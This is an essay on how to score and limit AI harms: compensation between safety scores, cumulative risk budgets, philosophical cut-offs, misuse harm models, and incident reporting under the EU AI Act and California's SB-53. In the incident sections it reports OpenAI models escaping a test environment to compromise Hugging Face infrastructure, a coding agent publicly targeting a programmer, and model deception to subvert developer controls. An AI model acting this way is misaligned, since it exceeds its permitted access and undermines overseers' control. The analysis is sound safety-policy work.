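Testing can't provide a complete guarantee. According to *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026), an exact guarantee for each individual prompt is impossible with limited data unless one makes strong assumptions. Weaker guarantees are possible. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) calculates rigorous bounds on the chance of a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. That chance usually stays above zero even after safety training. *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) steers a model as it generates text and aims for a probability of safety that approaches one. With the method in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language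 Models* (2026), the developer limits the chance of a made-up answer to each question, and the system doesn't answer if it can't show that it will meet the limit.

### Means, products and vetoes

Composite indicators combine several measures into one score, so a good result on one measure can offset a bad result on another. Economists call this compensation. Suppose a reviewer scores three chatbots from 0 to 1 on privacy, medical safety and fairness.

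| Scores | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Veto below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 | passes |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.62 | fails |
| 1.0, 1.0, 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.46 | fails |

An arithmetic mean allows full compensation, since a point gained on one score makes up for a point lost on another. The geometric mean, which is the cube root of the three scores' product, allows less compensation, and the veto allows none.

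The best-known switch from one mean to the other is in the Human Development Index, which the United Nations Development Programme uses to compare countries by health, education and income. Until 2010 it was an arithmetic mean of the three. Since then it has been

(health × education × income)^(1/3)

so a country can no longer fully make up for poor health with high income. The economist Martin Ravallion objected that the new formula has troubling exchange rates of its own. If a country scores 0.6 for health and 0.2 for income, a gain of 0.01 in income makes up for a loss of about 0.03 in health. If its income score is 0.9, the same gain makes up for a loss of less than 0.01. The formula therefore puts the lowest price on health in the poorest countries. In an AI score, a small improvement in the weakest area would similarly excuse a larger decline in a strong one.

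A geometric mean also does much less to expose a weak component when there are many others. If a chatbot scores 0.99 on eleven hazards and 0.5 on a twelfth, its geometric mean is 0.94, only slightly below its arithmetic mean of 0.95.

AI safety grades often depend on the share of bad answers, which falls as good answers are added. AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, tests chatbots on twelve kinds of hazard and grades them from "Poor" to "Excellent". In version 1.0, the top grade requires that fewer than 0.1 per cent of answers violate the benchmark's standard. If a tester pools 1,000 prompts for each of the twelve hazards, eleven violations come to 0.09 per cent, even if all eleven concern self-harm, where the rate would be 1.1 per cent. Readers can see this only if the tester also publishes a grade for each hazard, as MLCommons does.

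Rejecting any system that falls below a minimum standard on even one hazard would prevent the dilution, but it could also reject good systems by chance. A good system with a 5 per cent chance of failing each of twelve independent tests by bad luck has a 46 per cent chance of failing at least one (1 − 0.95¹²). Reviewers who want a veto need enough prompts for each hazard to make such failures rare.

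### When benefits should count

A chatbot that refuses every request never gives an unsafe answer, so a rule that counts only unsafe answers will favour it. But needless refusals can also do harm. Someone who asks which painkillers are dangerous to combine, and gets a refusal, may take a dangerous combination.

Safety limits can also make a model learn less. After ordinary fine-tuning, Entesari and Fazlyab's small Qwen model solved 63 per cent of a set of school maths problems, but it gave harmful answers to 64 per cent of the dangerous prompts. With their limit, it gave harmful answers to 36 per cent of those prompts and solved only 27 per cent of the maths problems.

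It is better to treat a needless refusal as a failure in its own right than to let helpfulness offset some harm. Hounie and colleagues do this by requiring a high probability of refusal for each unsafe prompt and capping that probability for each safe prompt. Refusing everything would therefore break the limit for safe prompts, and helpfulness can't offset a dangerous answer.

The case for offsetting is much stronger when a system saves lives. In the United States, between 1.2 and 1.3 people die for every 100 million miles driven. In 2025, researchers at the robotaxi company Waymo compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving and reported 85 per cent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. If driverless cars achieve a similar reduction more widely, keeping them off the road until they are nearly perfect would lead to many avoidable deaths.

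The figure is weak evidence about deaths alone, because they are rare. By the rule of three, even a fleet with no deaths in 56.7 million miles could have a true rate of up to 5.3 deaths per 100 million miles, about four times the human rate.

Philip Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that a good average safety record isn't enough. He and the law professor William Widen propose that a computer driver should owe other people the same duty of care as a reasonable human driver. A court judging a driver who ran a red light considers what the driver did at that light, and ten years without an accident are no defence. Koopman also warns that an average can improve while risk shifts onto a vulnerable group, such as pedestrians.

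In late 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo's cars had illegally passed stopped school buses at least 19 times. Waymo recalled its software that December. Crash rates would not have shown the fault, because an illegal pass counts as a crash only if the car hits somebody.

These positions conflict less than they seem to because they concern different decisions. The decision to allow driverless cars at all depends on comparing totals, including the lives the cars save. But how the rest of the fleet drove that day is irrelevant to whether one car should have passed a school bus.

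Suppose a fleet of self-driving cars replaces human drivers who would have killed 100 people, and it kills 20, three of them because the software ignored stop signals. The 80 lives saved are a strong reason to keep the fleet running while engineers fix the fault. But a company safety score that subtracted the 100 expected deaths from the 20 actual ones would be −80, and nobody could tell from that number that three people had died from a fixable fault.

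Scoring failures separately from lives saved might lead a regulator to ban a fleet that does far more good than harm, because three named victims attract more attention than 80 people who never learn that they were saved. Publishing the estimate of lives saved next to the failures, with its margin of error, would reduce that danger without hiding either number.

### Repairing a harm and earning credit elsewhere

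Philosophers have discussed offsetting mainly in connection with climate change. John Broome argues in *Climate Matters* that people who emit greenhouse gases do an injustice to those who suffer from them, but that they can avoid this injustice by paying to keep an equal amount out of the atmosphere. Offsetting works because the gases mix and the damage depends on the total. If someone emits a tonne and prevents a tonne, the total is the same as if they had done neither.

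Few AI harms go into a common pool where good behaviour can offset them. Delays in a company's support queue might be an exception. If an agent adds 50 needless requests and immediately resolves 50 others of the same size, the waiting time stays about the same. But when an agent leaks a patient's medical record, protecting a second patient's record does nothing for the first. Good behaviour towards one user also can't offset additive harms such as flattery to another, because each user has a separate total.

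In *Offsetting and Risk Imposition*, Christian Barry and Garrett Cullity ask whether someone may impose an otherwise excessive risk if they also reduce risk by the same amount, and conclude that this is sometimes permissible, but not always. The answer seems to depend largely on who bears the risk. If an agent's operator raises a customer's risk of data loss with one change and lowers it by as much with another, the customer is no worse off. But if the second change protects only other customers, the first customer bears the whole increase.

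If an assistant leaks a patient's medical record and the company gets the recipient to delete it unread, the company has prevented most of the harm, and the harm score should reflect that. If the company pays the patient, it has compensated the right person but hasn't restored their privacy, so the payment should be recorded as compensation and shouldn't reduce the harm score. Giving a million other users better medical advice is valuable and may justify keeping the assistant in service, but it doesn't help the patient whose record was leaked.

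Offsetting could also weaken a company's incentive to prevent leaks. A company that repairs leaks still has a reason to prevent them, because repairs are expensive and often incomplete. If good results elsewhere could cancel a leak, a company with enough satisfied users could treat the next leak as already offset.

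## Setting limits on small risks that are repeated many times

Even if good results can't cancel a breach, a company still has to decide how much risk of a breach to accept. An assistant that reads medical records might show a patient's record to the wrong person, and an agent that tidies folders might delete the only copy of a file. A company that accepted no risk would have to forbid nearly everything these systems do.

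A limit on the risk of each action does not limit the total risk, which grows with the number of actions. Suppose a company allows an action only if its chance of causing a breach is below 1 in 10 million, and each action its assistant takes has a chance of 1 in 100 million. Every action meets the limit, but after a billion actions the company should still expect 10 breaches (1,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000,000).

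If each action has a probability p of causing a breach, and the actions are independent, the chance of at least one breach in N actions is

1 − (1 − p)^N

Here (1 − p)^N is the chance of no breach at all. At 1 in 100 million per action, the results are:

| Actions | Expected breaches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.01 | 1% |
| 10 million | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 100 million | 1 | 63% |
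| 1 billion | 10 | 99.995% |

To keep the chance of any breach in a billion actions to 1 per cent, the company would need a limit of about 1 in 100 billion per action, 10,000 times stricter than the one it chose. Setting a sensible limit per action requires knowing how many actions there will be.

### When failures share a cause

AI failures are often not independent, because every copy of a model has the same weaknesses and one bad update can reach all of them. Suppose a new version has a 1 in 10 chance of containing a fault. If it does, each action has a 1 in 10 million chance of causing a breach; otherwise the chance is zero. The average risk per action is still 1 in 100 million, and the expected number of breaches in a billion actions is still 10. But there is a 90 per cent chance of no breaches at all and a 10 per cent chance of about 100.

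A company that limits only the chance of at least one breach would consider this version much safer, because that chance is 10 per cent instead of nearly 100. But the expected harm is the same, and a hundred breaches from one fault may be harder to deal with than ten unrelated ones. The company should also report the expected number of breaches and the size of the bad case.

A shared cause makes early experience more informative. A faulty version would have about a 95 per cent chance of causing a breach within 30 million actions. If none occurs, the chance that the version is faulty drops from 10 per cent to about 0.6 per cent, and the expected number of breaches in the remaining 970 million actions drops from nearly 10 to about 0.5. This is a good argument for releasing a new version gradually.

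Safeguards can fail together too. Two filters that each miss 1 leak in 10,000 would together miss 1 in 100 million if their failures were independent. But if the second filter misses 1 in 100 of the leaks that got past the first, perhaps because the same odd phrasing confuses both, the pair misses 1 in a million.

### Two skiers and one bullet

Moral theories that forbid certain acts whatever good they would do face the same difficulty. Jackson and Smith ask how such a theory should treat an act that only might be of the forbidden kind (*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, 2006). Tarsney describes their main example in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*. Two skiers are each about to start an avalanche that will kill a different group of ten people, and a marksman can save each group only by shooting the skier who endangers it. The marksman's moral theory requires killing a deliberate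 attacker to save others but forbids killing an innocent person, and the marksman can't tell whether the skiers know what they are doing.

Suppose the theory allows a shot when the chance of innocence is below 5 per cent, and the chance is 4 per cent for each skier. The marksman should then shoot the first skier and also the second. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or 7.8 per cent, so the theory forbids shooting both. If a single bullet could hit both skiers, the verdict would seem to depend on how many bullets the marksman used. A coding agent's limit has the same flaw if two risky commands exceed it when run in one script but not when run separately.

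*Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010) extends the argument to every theory with lexical priority, in which no amount of one good can outweigh some other consideration. Such a theory can forbid any risk of a violation, which rules out almost everything. It can forbid an act only when a violation is certain, in which case it almost never applies. Or it can forbid risks above a cut-off, which conflicts with a principle Huemer calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". The principle is that if it is acceptable to do A whether or not one does B, and acceptable to do B whether or not one does A, then it should be acceptable to do both.

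A natural reply is to apply the cut-off to the whole series of acts. Huemer tests this on criminal trials. Suppose the cut-off for punishing an innocent person is 5 per cent, and courts convict only when the chance of innocence is 1 in 20,000. After about 1,000 convictions, the combined risk of having punished an innocent person exceeds 5 per cent, and the courts would have to stop convicting anyone.

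They would also have to decide whose convictions count. If every jury's convictions count, each one raises the standard of proof for the next trial. If only a juror's own past convictions count, two people on the same jury may need different amounts of evidence because one has served before. An AI company similarly has to decide whether the risks taken by one copy of a model count against the other copies.

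In *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith*, Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) defend the cut-off by basing the prohibition on what each individual is entitled to object to. The first skier can object to the risk of being shot while innocent, but not to the second skier's risk. Both risks are under 5 per cent, so the marksman may shoot both skiers, whether with one bullet or two.

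A limit on the risk to each person is useful for AI because it catches risks that accumulate for one individual. If each of the assistant's actions has a 1 in 100 million chance of causing a breach, a million actions involving the same patient's record give that patient about a 1 per cent chance of a breach. But if a billion actions each involve a different person, each person's risk stays at 1 in 100 million, and the limit does not protect the ten people whose records can be expected to be breached.

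Huemer's objection to this kind of view is harsher. Suppose each person's risk may not exceed 10 per cent. A soldier can end a war either by shooting a man who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being an innocent civilian, or by letting a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million civilians. The limit forbids the shot but allows the soldier to destroy the city, because each civilian's risk is only 10 per cent. Similarly, a limit of 1 in 100,000 per person would allow an update that is certain to expose one randomly chosen customer in every million. A limit on each person's risk therefore needs to be combined with a limit on the total risk.

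Tarsney would judge each choice separately and never add up the risks. Theories of this kind already forbid telling one lie to avoid telling five later, so they don't trade one choice against another. Tarsney admits a drawback, which is that the marksman may not hit both skiers with one bullet if that is the only way to hit both, but may do so if separate shots are also possible. The drawback would be worse for an AI service, since nobody would ever add up the billion small risks.

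Philosophy doesn't supply the number either. Tarsney derives a cut-off from the principle that one shouldn't choose an option if another is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some. In the simplest cases, the cut-off is 50 per cent. Tarsney accepts that this seems too lax for a judge who may be punishing an innocent person, and treats it as a minimum standard.

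Fixed cut-offs also give an agent no reason to choose the safest option when every option exceeds the limit. Lee-Stronach's *Morality, Uncertainty* proves that any rule that judges an act without comparing it to the alternatives has this defect. Suppose an agent is halfway through a faulty database migration, and continuing has a 1 in 100 chance of destroying the data while stopping has a 1 in 10 chance. A limit of 1 in 10 million forbids both, even though continuing is safer. Any such limit should come with an instruction to take the least risky option when all of them exceed it.

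### Whether a breach has a price

Huemer's own solution is to drop absolute priority and give a violation a very large but finite weight W. An action that has a probability p of causing a violation then has p × W counted against it. Suppose a violation weighs as much as a million minor benefits, such as saving somebody a few minutes. A risk of 1 in 100 million then weighs as much as a hundredth of a minor benefit, and almost any useful action outweighs that. The risks of a billion such actions add up to 10 million minor benefits, however the actions are grouped.

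This also fits ordinary behaviour. Martin Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, notes that many people would drive to a pharmacy to cure a friend's headache, although the drive might kill someone. If avoiding any risk of death, however small, had strict priority over curing headaches, the drive would be wrong.

The best argument on the other side is that a large enough total benefit can outweigh any wrong with a finite weight. At a weight of a million, a company could publish a patient's record on purpose if that brought a minor benefit to 1,000,001 other people. Most people would call this wrong, and raising the weight to a billion would only increase the number of people who had to benefit. Lee-Stronach's explanation is that the value of doing good can depend on not doing certain wrongs to achieve it, so benefits obtained by a serious wrong may count for little or nothing.

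Lee-Stronach shows that two kinds of rule can respect this idea and still handle risk consistently. One minimises expected wrongdoing and considers benefits only to break ties, so it would forbid the drive to the pharmacy. The other caps the total value of the benefits that can be weighed against a wrong. If a breach counts as a loss of 1,000 and the benefits can never total more than 999, they can never justify a certain breach but can justify a small risk of one. However, the cap makes the last person's benefit count for less because many others have benefited too, which is harder to explain. If the cap covered a whole year of the assistant's work, ten expected breaches would count as a loss of 10,000, and no benefit could justify running the service.

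Smith shows that if strict priority is kept but negligible risks are ignored, someone could easily get round the rule by dividing a risk into smaller ones. Suppose a pile of 10 million pills contains ten that are poisoned, the rest cure headaches, and the rule ignores any risk below 1 in 5 million. A random pill has a 1 in a million chance of killing, which is too high to ignore. But if each poisoned pill is listed as a separate outcome, each has a chance of 1 in 10 million, and the rule ignores all ten. If the safe pills are also listed separately, the rule ignores every outcome.

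Smith would therefore ignore a risk only if the outcome would be abnormal, meaning it would need a special explanation, such as failed brakes. Drawing a poisoned pill from a pile that contains some needs no special explanation, however finely someone divides the outcomes. For AI, this test would distinguish a leak that a model's ordinary randomness can produce from one that happens only if two sound safeguards fail. Over many repetitions, though, the test could dismiss deaths that are almost certain to happen, because under Smith's rule for combining outcomes, a crash somewhere in a billion drives is no less abnormal than a crash on one particular drive.

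For an AI operator, the finite weight is better for planning because it is the only one of these rules that both allows useful work and adds up repeated risks properly. The operator can still forbid any action it knows will cause a breach. Huemer would object that an operator expecting ten breaches also knows there will be victims, and the distinction between known and statistical victims is hard to defend in principle. In practice, though, the operator can always refrain from a deliberate breach, but it can avoid all accidental ones only by closing the service.

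### Dividing a risk budget

A risk budget is a fixed total probability or expected amount of harm, shared out over all actions in a period. Suppose an agent service takes a billion actions a month, and its operator accepts 0.01 expected losses of irreplaceable data a month. An equal share would be 1 in 100 billion per action, whether the action is answering a question or wiping a disk. The operator would do better to divide the budget by use:

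| Use | Actions a month | Share of the budget | Average risk allowed per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | 990 million | 0.002 | 1 in 495 billion |
| Editing files | 9 million | 0.003 | 1 in 3 billion |
| Deleting files | 1 million | 0.005 | 1 in 200 million |

When deletions have used up their share of the risk, the operator can require a backup or a person's approval for further deletions that month instead of stopping the service. The operator should also cap the risk to any single customer, since otherwise one customer could bear the whole 0.01.

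The same risk budget can seem small or large depending on the period used to state it. A rate of 0.01 a month gives an 11 per cent chance of at least one loss in a year and a 70 per cent chance in ten years. If the budget resets each month, the operator could run one risky migration on the 31st and another on the 1st. A rolling thirty-day total would prevent this.

The simplest way to cheat is to split one budget into several. If each agent has its own budget, an operator can give one job to ten agents and get ten budgets. It can also start a new budget with each version of the model, or divide "data loss" into lost photos, lost messages and lost documents, each with a separate allowance. An operator might also relabel work, logging live work as a test or recording deletions as edits once the deletion share has run out. A single account for each kind of harm, covering every agent and version,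 blocks most of these tricks. A reviewer can check for the rest by describing the same work in two ways and seeing whether the total changes.

The estimate of p is harder to check. A program can enforce a privacy-loss budget because it can calculate how much privacy loss each answer adds, but an operator usually has to estimate the risk of a deletion from very few breaches. Halving the estimate doubles the number of deletions the budget allows, so the team that wants to run the deletions shouldn't make the estimate.

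### Attempts, success and harm per event

A budget for breaches treats them all as equally bad. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, include severity in a model of how criminals might misuse AI. For each type of attack,

expected harm = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm from each success. They calculate this with and without AI and take the difference. Their baseline for stealing login details is 80 million attempts, a 10 per cent success rate and $10,000 per success, which comes to $80 billion a year. If AI raised the number of attempts by a tenth and the success rate to 11 per cent, the total would be $96.8 billion, and AI would have added $16.8 billion.

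The model can calculate P from the stages of an attack. If an attacker has to complete every stage, it multiplies the chance of success at each stage, given success at the earlier ones. If there are alternative routes, it uses the repeated-risk formula, allowing the risks to differ. With a 30 per cent chance of getting in through a deceptive email and a 20 per cent chance through a software flaw, the chance of getting in by at least one route is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 44 per cent.

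The cyber version of the model does not account for correlation between stages, which can cause large errors. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and pass each of three stages 90 per cent of the time, while the other half pass each stage 10 per cent of the time. Multiplying the average pass rate of 50 per cent across the three stages gives an overall success rate of 12.5 per cent, but the true rate is 36.5 per cent.

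Anterola and colleagues multiply the added harm by an exposure figure that depends on how the developer releases the model. Public access through an online interface counts as 1, and access for vetted customers as less than 1. Open weights, which anyone can download, may count as more than 1 because people can copy the model and remove its safeguards.

They estimate that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) would add $67.9 billion of harm a year. Restrictions would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 per cent of the public level to bring this below $1 billion, or to about 0.74 per cent to bring it below $500 million. They present these figures as targets for auditors to check and don't claim that any existing scheme meets them.

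Most of the model's inputs are the paper's own assumptions. The total depends on an estimate that cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. At the low end, public access would still add nearly $14 billion in harm, so the conclusion that it adds more than $1 billion is fairly robust to that uncertainty, but the conclusion about vetted access is not. The model also leaves out the benefits of AI that helps defenders. If defensive AI prevented three quarters of the added harm from low-skill crime, the total would be $30.7 billion.

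A single exposure figure can also fail to show who still has access. Low-skill crime accounts for $49.65 billion of the total harm and more capable attackers for $18.25 billion. If vetting kept out 99 per cent of low-skill criminals but only half of the more capable attackers, about $9.6 billion would remain, or 14 per cent of the original harm. The full version of the formula therefore allows a separate exposure figure for each type of attack.

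The $1 billion benchmark comes from SB-53, a 2025 California law that applies it to damage from a single incident. Anterola and colleagues apply it to a yearly total of mostly small crimes, and they acknowledge the mismatch. Because the total multiplies frequency by severity, many small thefts can produce the same total as a small chance of a disaster. A government that considers the disaster worse also needs to limit the chance of any event above a stated size.

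They use the same formula for biological weapons but give no estimate of total harm. Sophisticated attacks have been so rare that there are no outcomes to check the numbers against.

### Thresholds for intolerable risk

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) distinguish thresholds based on the computing power behind a model, on what the model can do, and on the likelihood and severity of harm. Computing power is a common first filter. Capability is an imperfect proxy for risk, but estimates of the risk itself may cover a very wide range when the event is rare or new.

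Proposals differ in the kind of harm they count and in whether they give a number:

| Proposal | What crosses the threshold | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 ("High" level for cyber) | A model that removes bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations | Capability |
| Google DeepMind's framework, September 2025 | Enough help with major cyberattacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Expected harm, without a figure |
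| SB-53 | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident | Size of a single event |
| Raman and colleagues | Severe harm from misuse, malfunction or a chain of events, including discrimination and economic loss | Likelihood and severity, with a margin of safety |
| Anterola and colleagues | Any full completion of a standard simulated cyberattack | Capability |

Raman and colleagues' proposal is the only one in the table that explicitly covers harms that build up. They expect the most probable insidious risks, such as large-scale discrimination, to come from the cumulative effect of AI systems in critical fields. This is an advantage over a rule triggered only by a single incident with 50 deaths, but someone would have to measure the accumulated harm before the threshold could be enforced.

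A capability threshold, like a limit per action, applies equally to a model with a thousand users and one with a billion, even though the expected harm may differ a millionfold. Its advantage is that developers can test capability before release, when nobody knows how many people will use the model. The threshold is therefore better for deciding when a developer must estimate the expected harm than for deciding whether that harm is acceptable.

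Even a capability test depends on repetition. Anterola and colleagues' threshold uses a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed in 2 of 10 runs and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. To prevent one lucky run from deciding the result, the threshold requires the lower confidence bound on the completion rate to be above zero. But with the statistical method they name, one lucky run is enough to put that bound above zero.

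The opposite error is more worrying. A model that completes the attack 1 per cent of the time has a 90 per cent chance of failing every one of ten test runs. But criminals who made a thousand attempts under similar conditions would succeed about ten times. Raman and colleagues recommend erring on the side of safety when data are limited. A tester could do that by treating the threshold as crossed until the model had completed about 300 runs without a success. By the rule of three, that would put an upper bound of about 1 per cent on the success rate.

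## Testing the rules against incident law and past incidents

Companies and regulators choose thresholds before they know what will go wrong. A reviewer can later test a scoring rule by applying it to past incidents and checking which ones it would have missed.

Suppose a rule requires a report whenever a single reply causes serious injury. The reviewer collects past incidents, decides which deserved a report, and then applies the rule to each, using only the evidence available at the time. When the rule misses an incident, the reviewer changes one detail at a time until the result changes. If a case with a thousand mildly harmed users goes unreported, and so does the same case with a million, the number of victims doesn't affect the result. The collection should also include minor incidents that don't deserve a report, because otherwise a rule that required a report for every incident would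 pass the test.

### Ten incidents and eight criteria

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) tested eight criteria this way. The criteria determine whether an AI incident needs a coordinated international response ("escalate"), shared information or support ("alert"), or neither ("discard").

A reviewer applies the eight criteria in order. The first two exclude incidents that AI did not help to cause and incidents outside the framework's scope. Under the third, the reviewer immediately escalates a short list of events, even if no harm has followed yet: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it up), and loss of control by the developer. Gomez and colleagues took this idea from the World Health Organization's rules, which require a country to report even one case of smallpox. Under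 the fourth, the reviewer groups incidents that share a root cause, and under the fifth, rates the harm on a scale where Level 4 is "severe" and Level 5 "catastrophic". The last three cover spread across borders, irreversible damage and near misses.

| Incident | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-sponsored cyber-espionage using Anthropic's Claude Code | Escalate | Immediate escalation |
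| Mass production of sexual images without consent, using the chatbot Grok | Escalate | Severe when grouped |
| Psychological harm to chatbot users | Escalate | Severe when grouped |
| Influence campaigns funded by Russian military intelligence | Escalate | Shared cause, several countries, irreversible |
| Propaganda planted in AI training data | Escalate | Shared cause, several countries, irreversible |
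| Exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert | Near miss |
| Coding agent that publicly targeted a programmer who had rejected its work | Alert | Warning sign without severe harm |
| Alleged plot to make the poison ricin | Discard | AI's role unconfirmed |
| Military use of AI to choose targets | Discard | Out of scope |
| Alleged failure to warn authorities before a school shooting | Discard | AI not a cause |

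The near-miss criterion is meant for cases like Moltbook, in which security researchers got into the database in under three minutes and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. The harm rated only Level 2 or 3, but a criminal with the same access could have done Level 4 or 5 harm.

Many scoring rules would miss cases like the school shooting. OpenAI's systems had allegedly flagged violent conversations with the attacker, and the company did not alert the authorities. The framework excludes the case because AI didn't cause the shooting. A metric that scores only a system's outputs and actions would also miss it, because the alleged failure was an omission by the company. To count such cases, an operator needs a separate definition for warnings it should have passed on.

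Ten incidents are too few to show that the criteria are reliable. A rule that got ten out of ten randomly chosen incidents right could still be wrong about 26 per cent of the time. Gomez and colleagues instead chose incidents to cover different kinds of risk, and they applied their own criteria, which they acknowledge involved judgement calls. They also included no routine complaints, so the test can't show how often the criteria would raise a false alarm. The test is much better evidence about the kinds of harm a rule can miss.

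### Grouping incidents by cause

At the peak, Grok's users generated about 6,700 sexual images of real people an hour, including some of children. Thousands of users did this without coordinating. Gomez and colleagues estimate that each image might rate Level 2 or 3, so a rule that scored each image separately would never trigger escalation. Grouped by their common cause, the images reached Level 4 or 5.

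Grouping matters less for the images than this suggests, because a rule that treats a single such image as a breach would have caught the first one. The severity scale made each image look minor. Grouping is essential for psychological harm, because a reviewer who read the conversations separately would find most of them unremarkable.

The evidence for that second case has a weakness. Gomez and colleagues rely on OpenAI's figure of 0.07 per cent of weekly users, which doesn't measure harm caused by ChatGPT, and they wrongly describe it as including suicidal thoughts. They also cite reported hospitalisations and deaths, but they accept that nobody can determine whether the harm in an individual interaction would have happened without the AI.

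The scores are inconsistent. The framework requires Level 4 to escalate either case on severity, yet Gomez and colleagues also report that neither case reached Level 4 in any single category of harm under their numerical descriptions of each level. Both reached Level 3 in several categories, but the framework has no way to combine those scores. Strictly applied, the severity criterion would have missed both cases even after grouping, so the two escalations depended partly on the assessors' judgement that the harm was obviously severe.

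The levels only rank harms, so adding them up would not be a sound fix. A better option is to escalate when a case reaches Level 3 in a stated number of categories. Assessors should then test that number on cases they did not use to choose it.

Grouping also depends on how broadly someone defines a cause. Nearly every chatbot incident belongs to one group if "the system uses a language model" counts as a shared cause, while no group becomes large if each wording of a harmful request counts as a separate cause. Gomez and colleagues allow causes that are technical, that lie in what a model can do, or that lie in the circumstances of its use, with a different time window for each. An operator could still avoid escalation by describing one missing safeguard as ten small faults, so someone outside the company should be able to check the grouping.

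A single company cannot see some groups of incidents. The cases of psychological harm involve several chatbots, so finding a pattern would require their developers to share data. Shared data still would not have revealed the Russian influence campaigns, which intelligence analysts, journalists and independent auditors pieced together from outside the AI systems.

### Serious incidents in the EU AI Act

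The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" (quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*) death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents* describes the definition as including events that "may cause" such harm, but the Act's wording is narrower.

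Gomez and colleagues are mostly right to conclude that the Act assesses incidents individually. However, according to the European Commission's draft guidance on the reporting duty, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), providers of high-risk AI systems must also report "widespread infringements". One type consists of acts with common features by the same operator in at least three member states. This groups acts together, but only if they break EU law, so it would not cover a chatbot that lawfully flatters millions of people.

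The words "incident or malfunctioning" also make it harder for harms that build up to qualify. A chatbot that flatters users because its developer trained it to please them may be working as intended. The draft guidance does include "significant drops in accuracy" among its examples of a malfunction, according to Hunton's *European Commission opens consultation on EU AI Act serious incident guidance*, so a gradual decline could count, but only if it led to one of the four results.

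The legislators knew that harm can accumulate. The European Commission's *Recital 29*, part of the Act's official explanation of its purposes, mentions "harms that may be accumulated over time". But it does so to explain the ban on manipulative and exploitative AI. It doesn't extend the reporting duty, and a recital isn't binding by itself.

General-purpose chatbots mostly fall under a different reporting duty. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must track serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay, under a provision quoted in actlegal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Commission has published a separate reporting template for them, and its draft guidance on high-risk systems does not cover them.

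The Commission does not appear to have published a final version of that guidance by early December 2026. A July amendment to the Act, published on EUR-Lex, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Those rules include the ones that classify systems as high-risk, so the reporting duty that formally began in August 2026 probably applies to few systems so far.

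The amendment may make grouping easier. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the AI Office will be the sole supervisor of AI systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model, and will receive serious incident reports. One office can notice a pattern across reports that would otherwise be scattered among national authorities.

Since 2 December 2026, the Act has also banned certain systems that generate realistic intimate images of people without their consent. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that the ban covers systems intended for this purpose, as well as other systems if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has no reasonable and adequate safeguards. A regulator can therefore act on a missing safeguard without deciding how many images would make the harm severe.

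An incident that is complete in one event is not always reportable either. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure, and OpenAI informed the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Act required a report in this case but may not require one for future incidents.

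### Critical safety incidents in California

The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB-53, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The law recognises four types:

- access to or theft of a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury
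- harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- deception by a model to subvert its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The well-known figures are in the definition of catastrophic risk, which is the risk that "a single incident" will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with certain weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

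Gomez and colleagues are right that SB-53 has no provision for adding incidents together. However, they present 50 casualties and $1 billion as the law's thresholds, when a single death is enough if it follows from stolen weights or loss of control. They also quote the definition of weight theft from the law's whistleblower section, which counts property damage, rather than the one from its reporting section, which doesn't. If thieves used stolen weights to empty bank accounts but injured nobody, an employee could be protected for raising it while the company had no duty to report it as weight theft. The duty to report is therefore narrower than Gomez and colleagues say, which strengthens their complaint that regulators may hear about stolen weights too late.

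A rule for adding incidents together would not be enough to bring the two grouped cases under SB-53, because the law excludes these harms by type, however many there are. Ordinary users requested the images, and no model stole anything, escaped control or helped to build a weapon. A suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot is a death, but not obviously one caused by loss of control.

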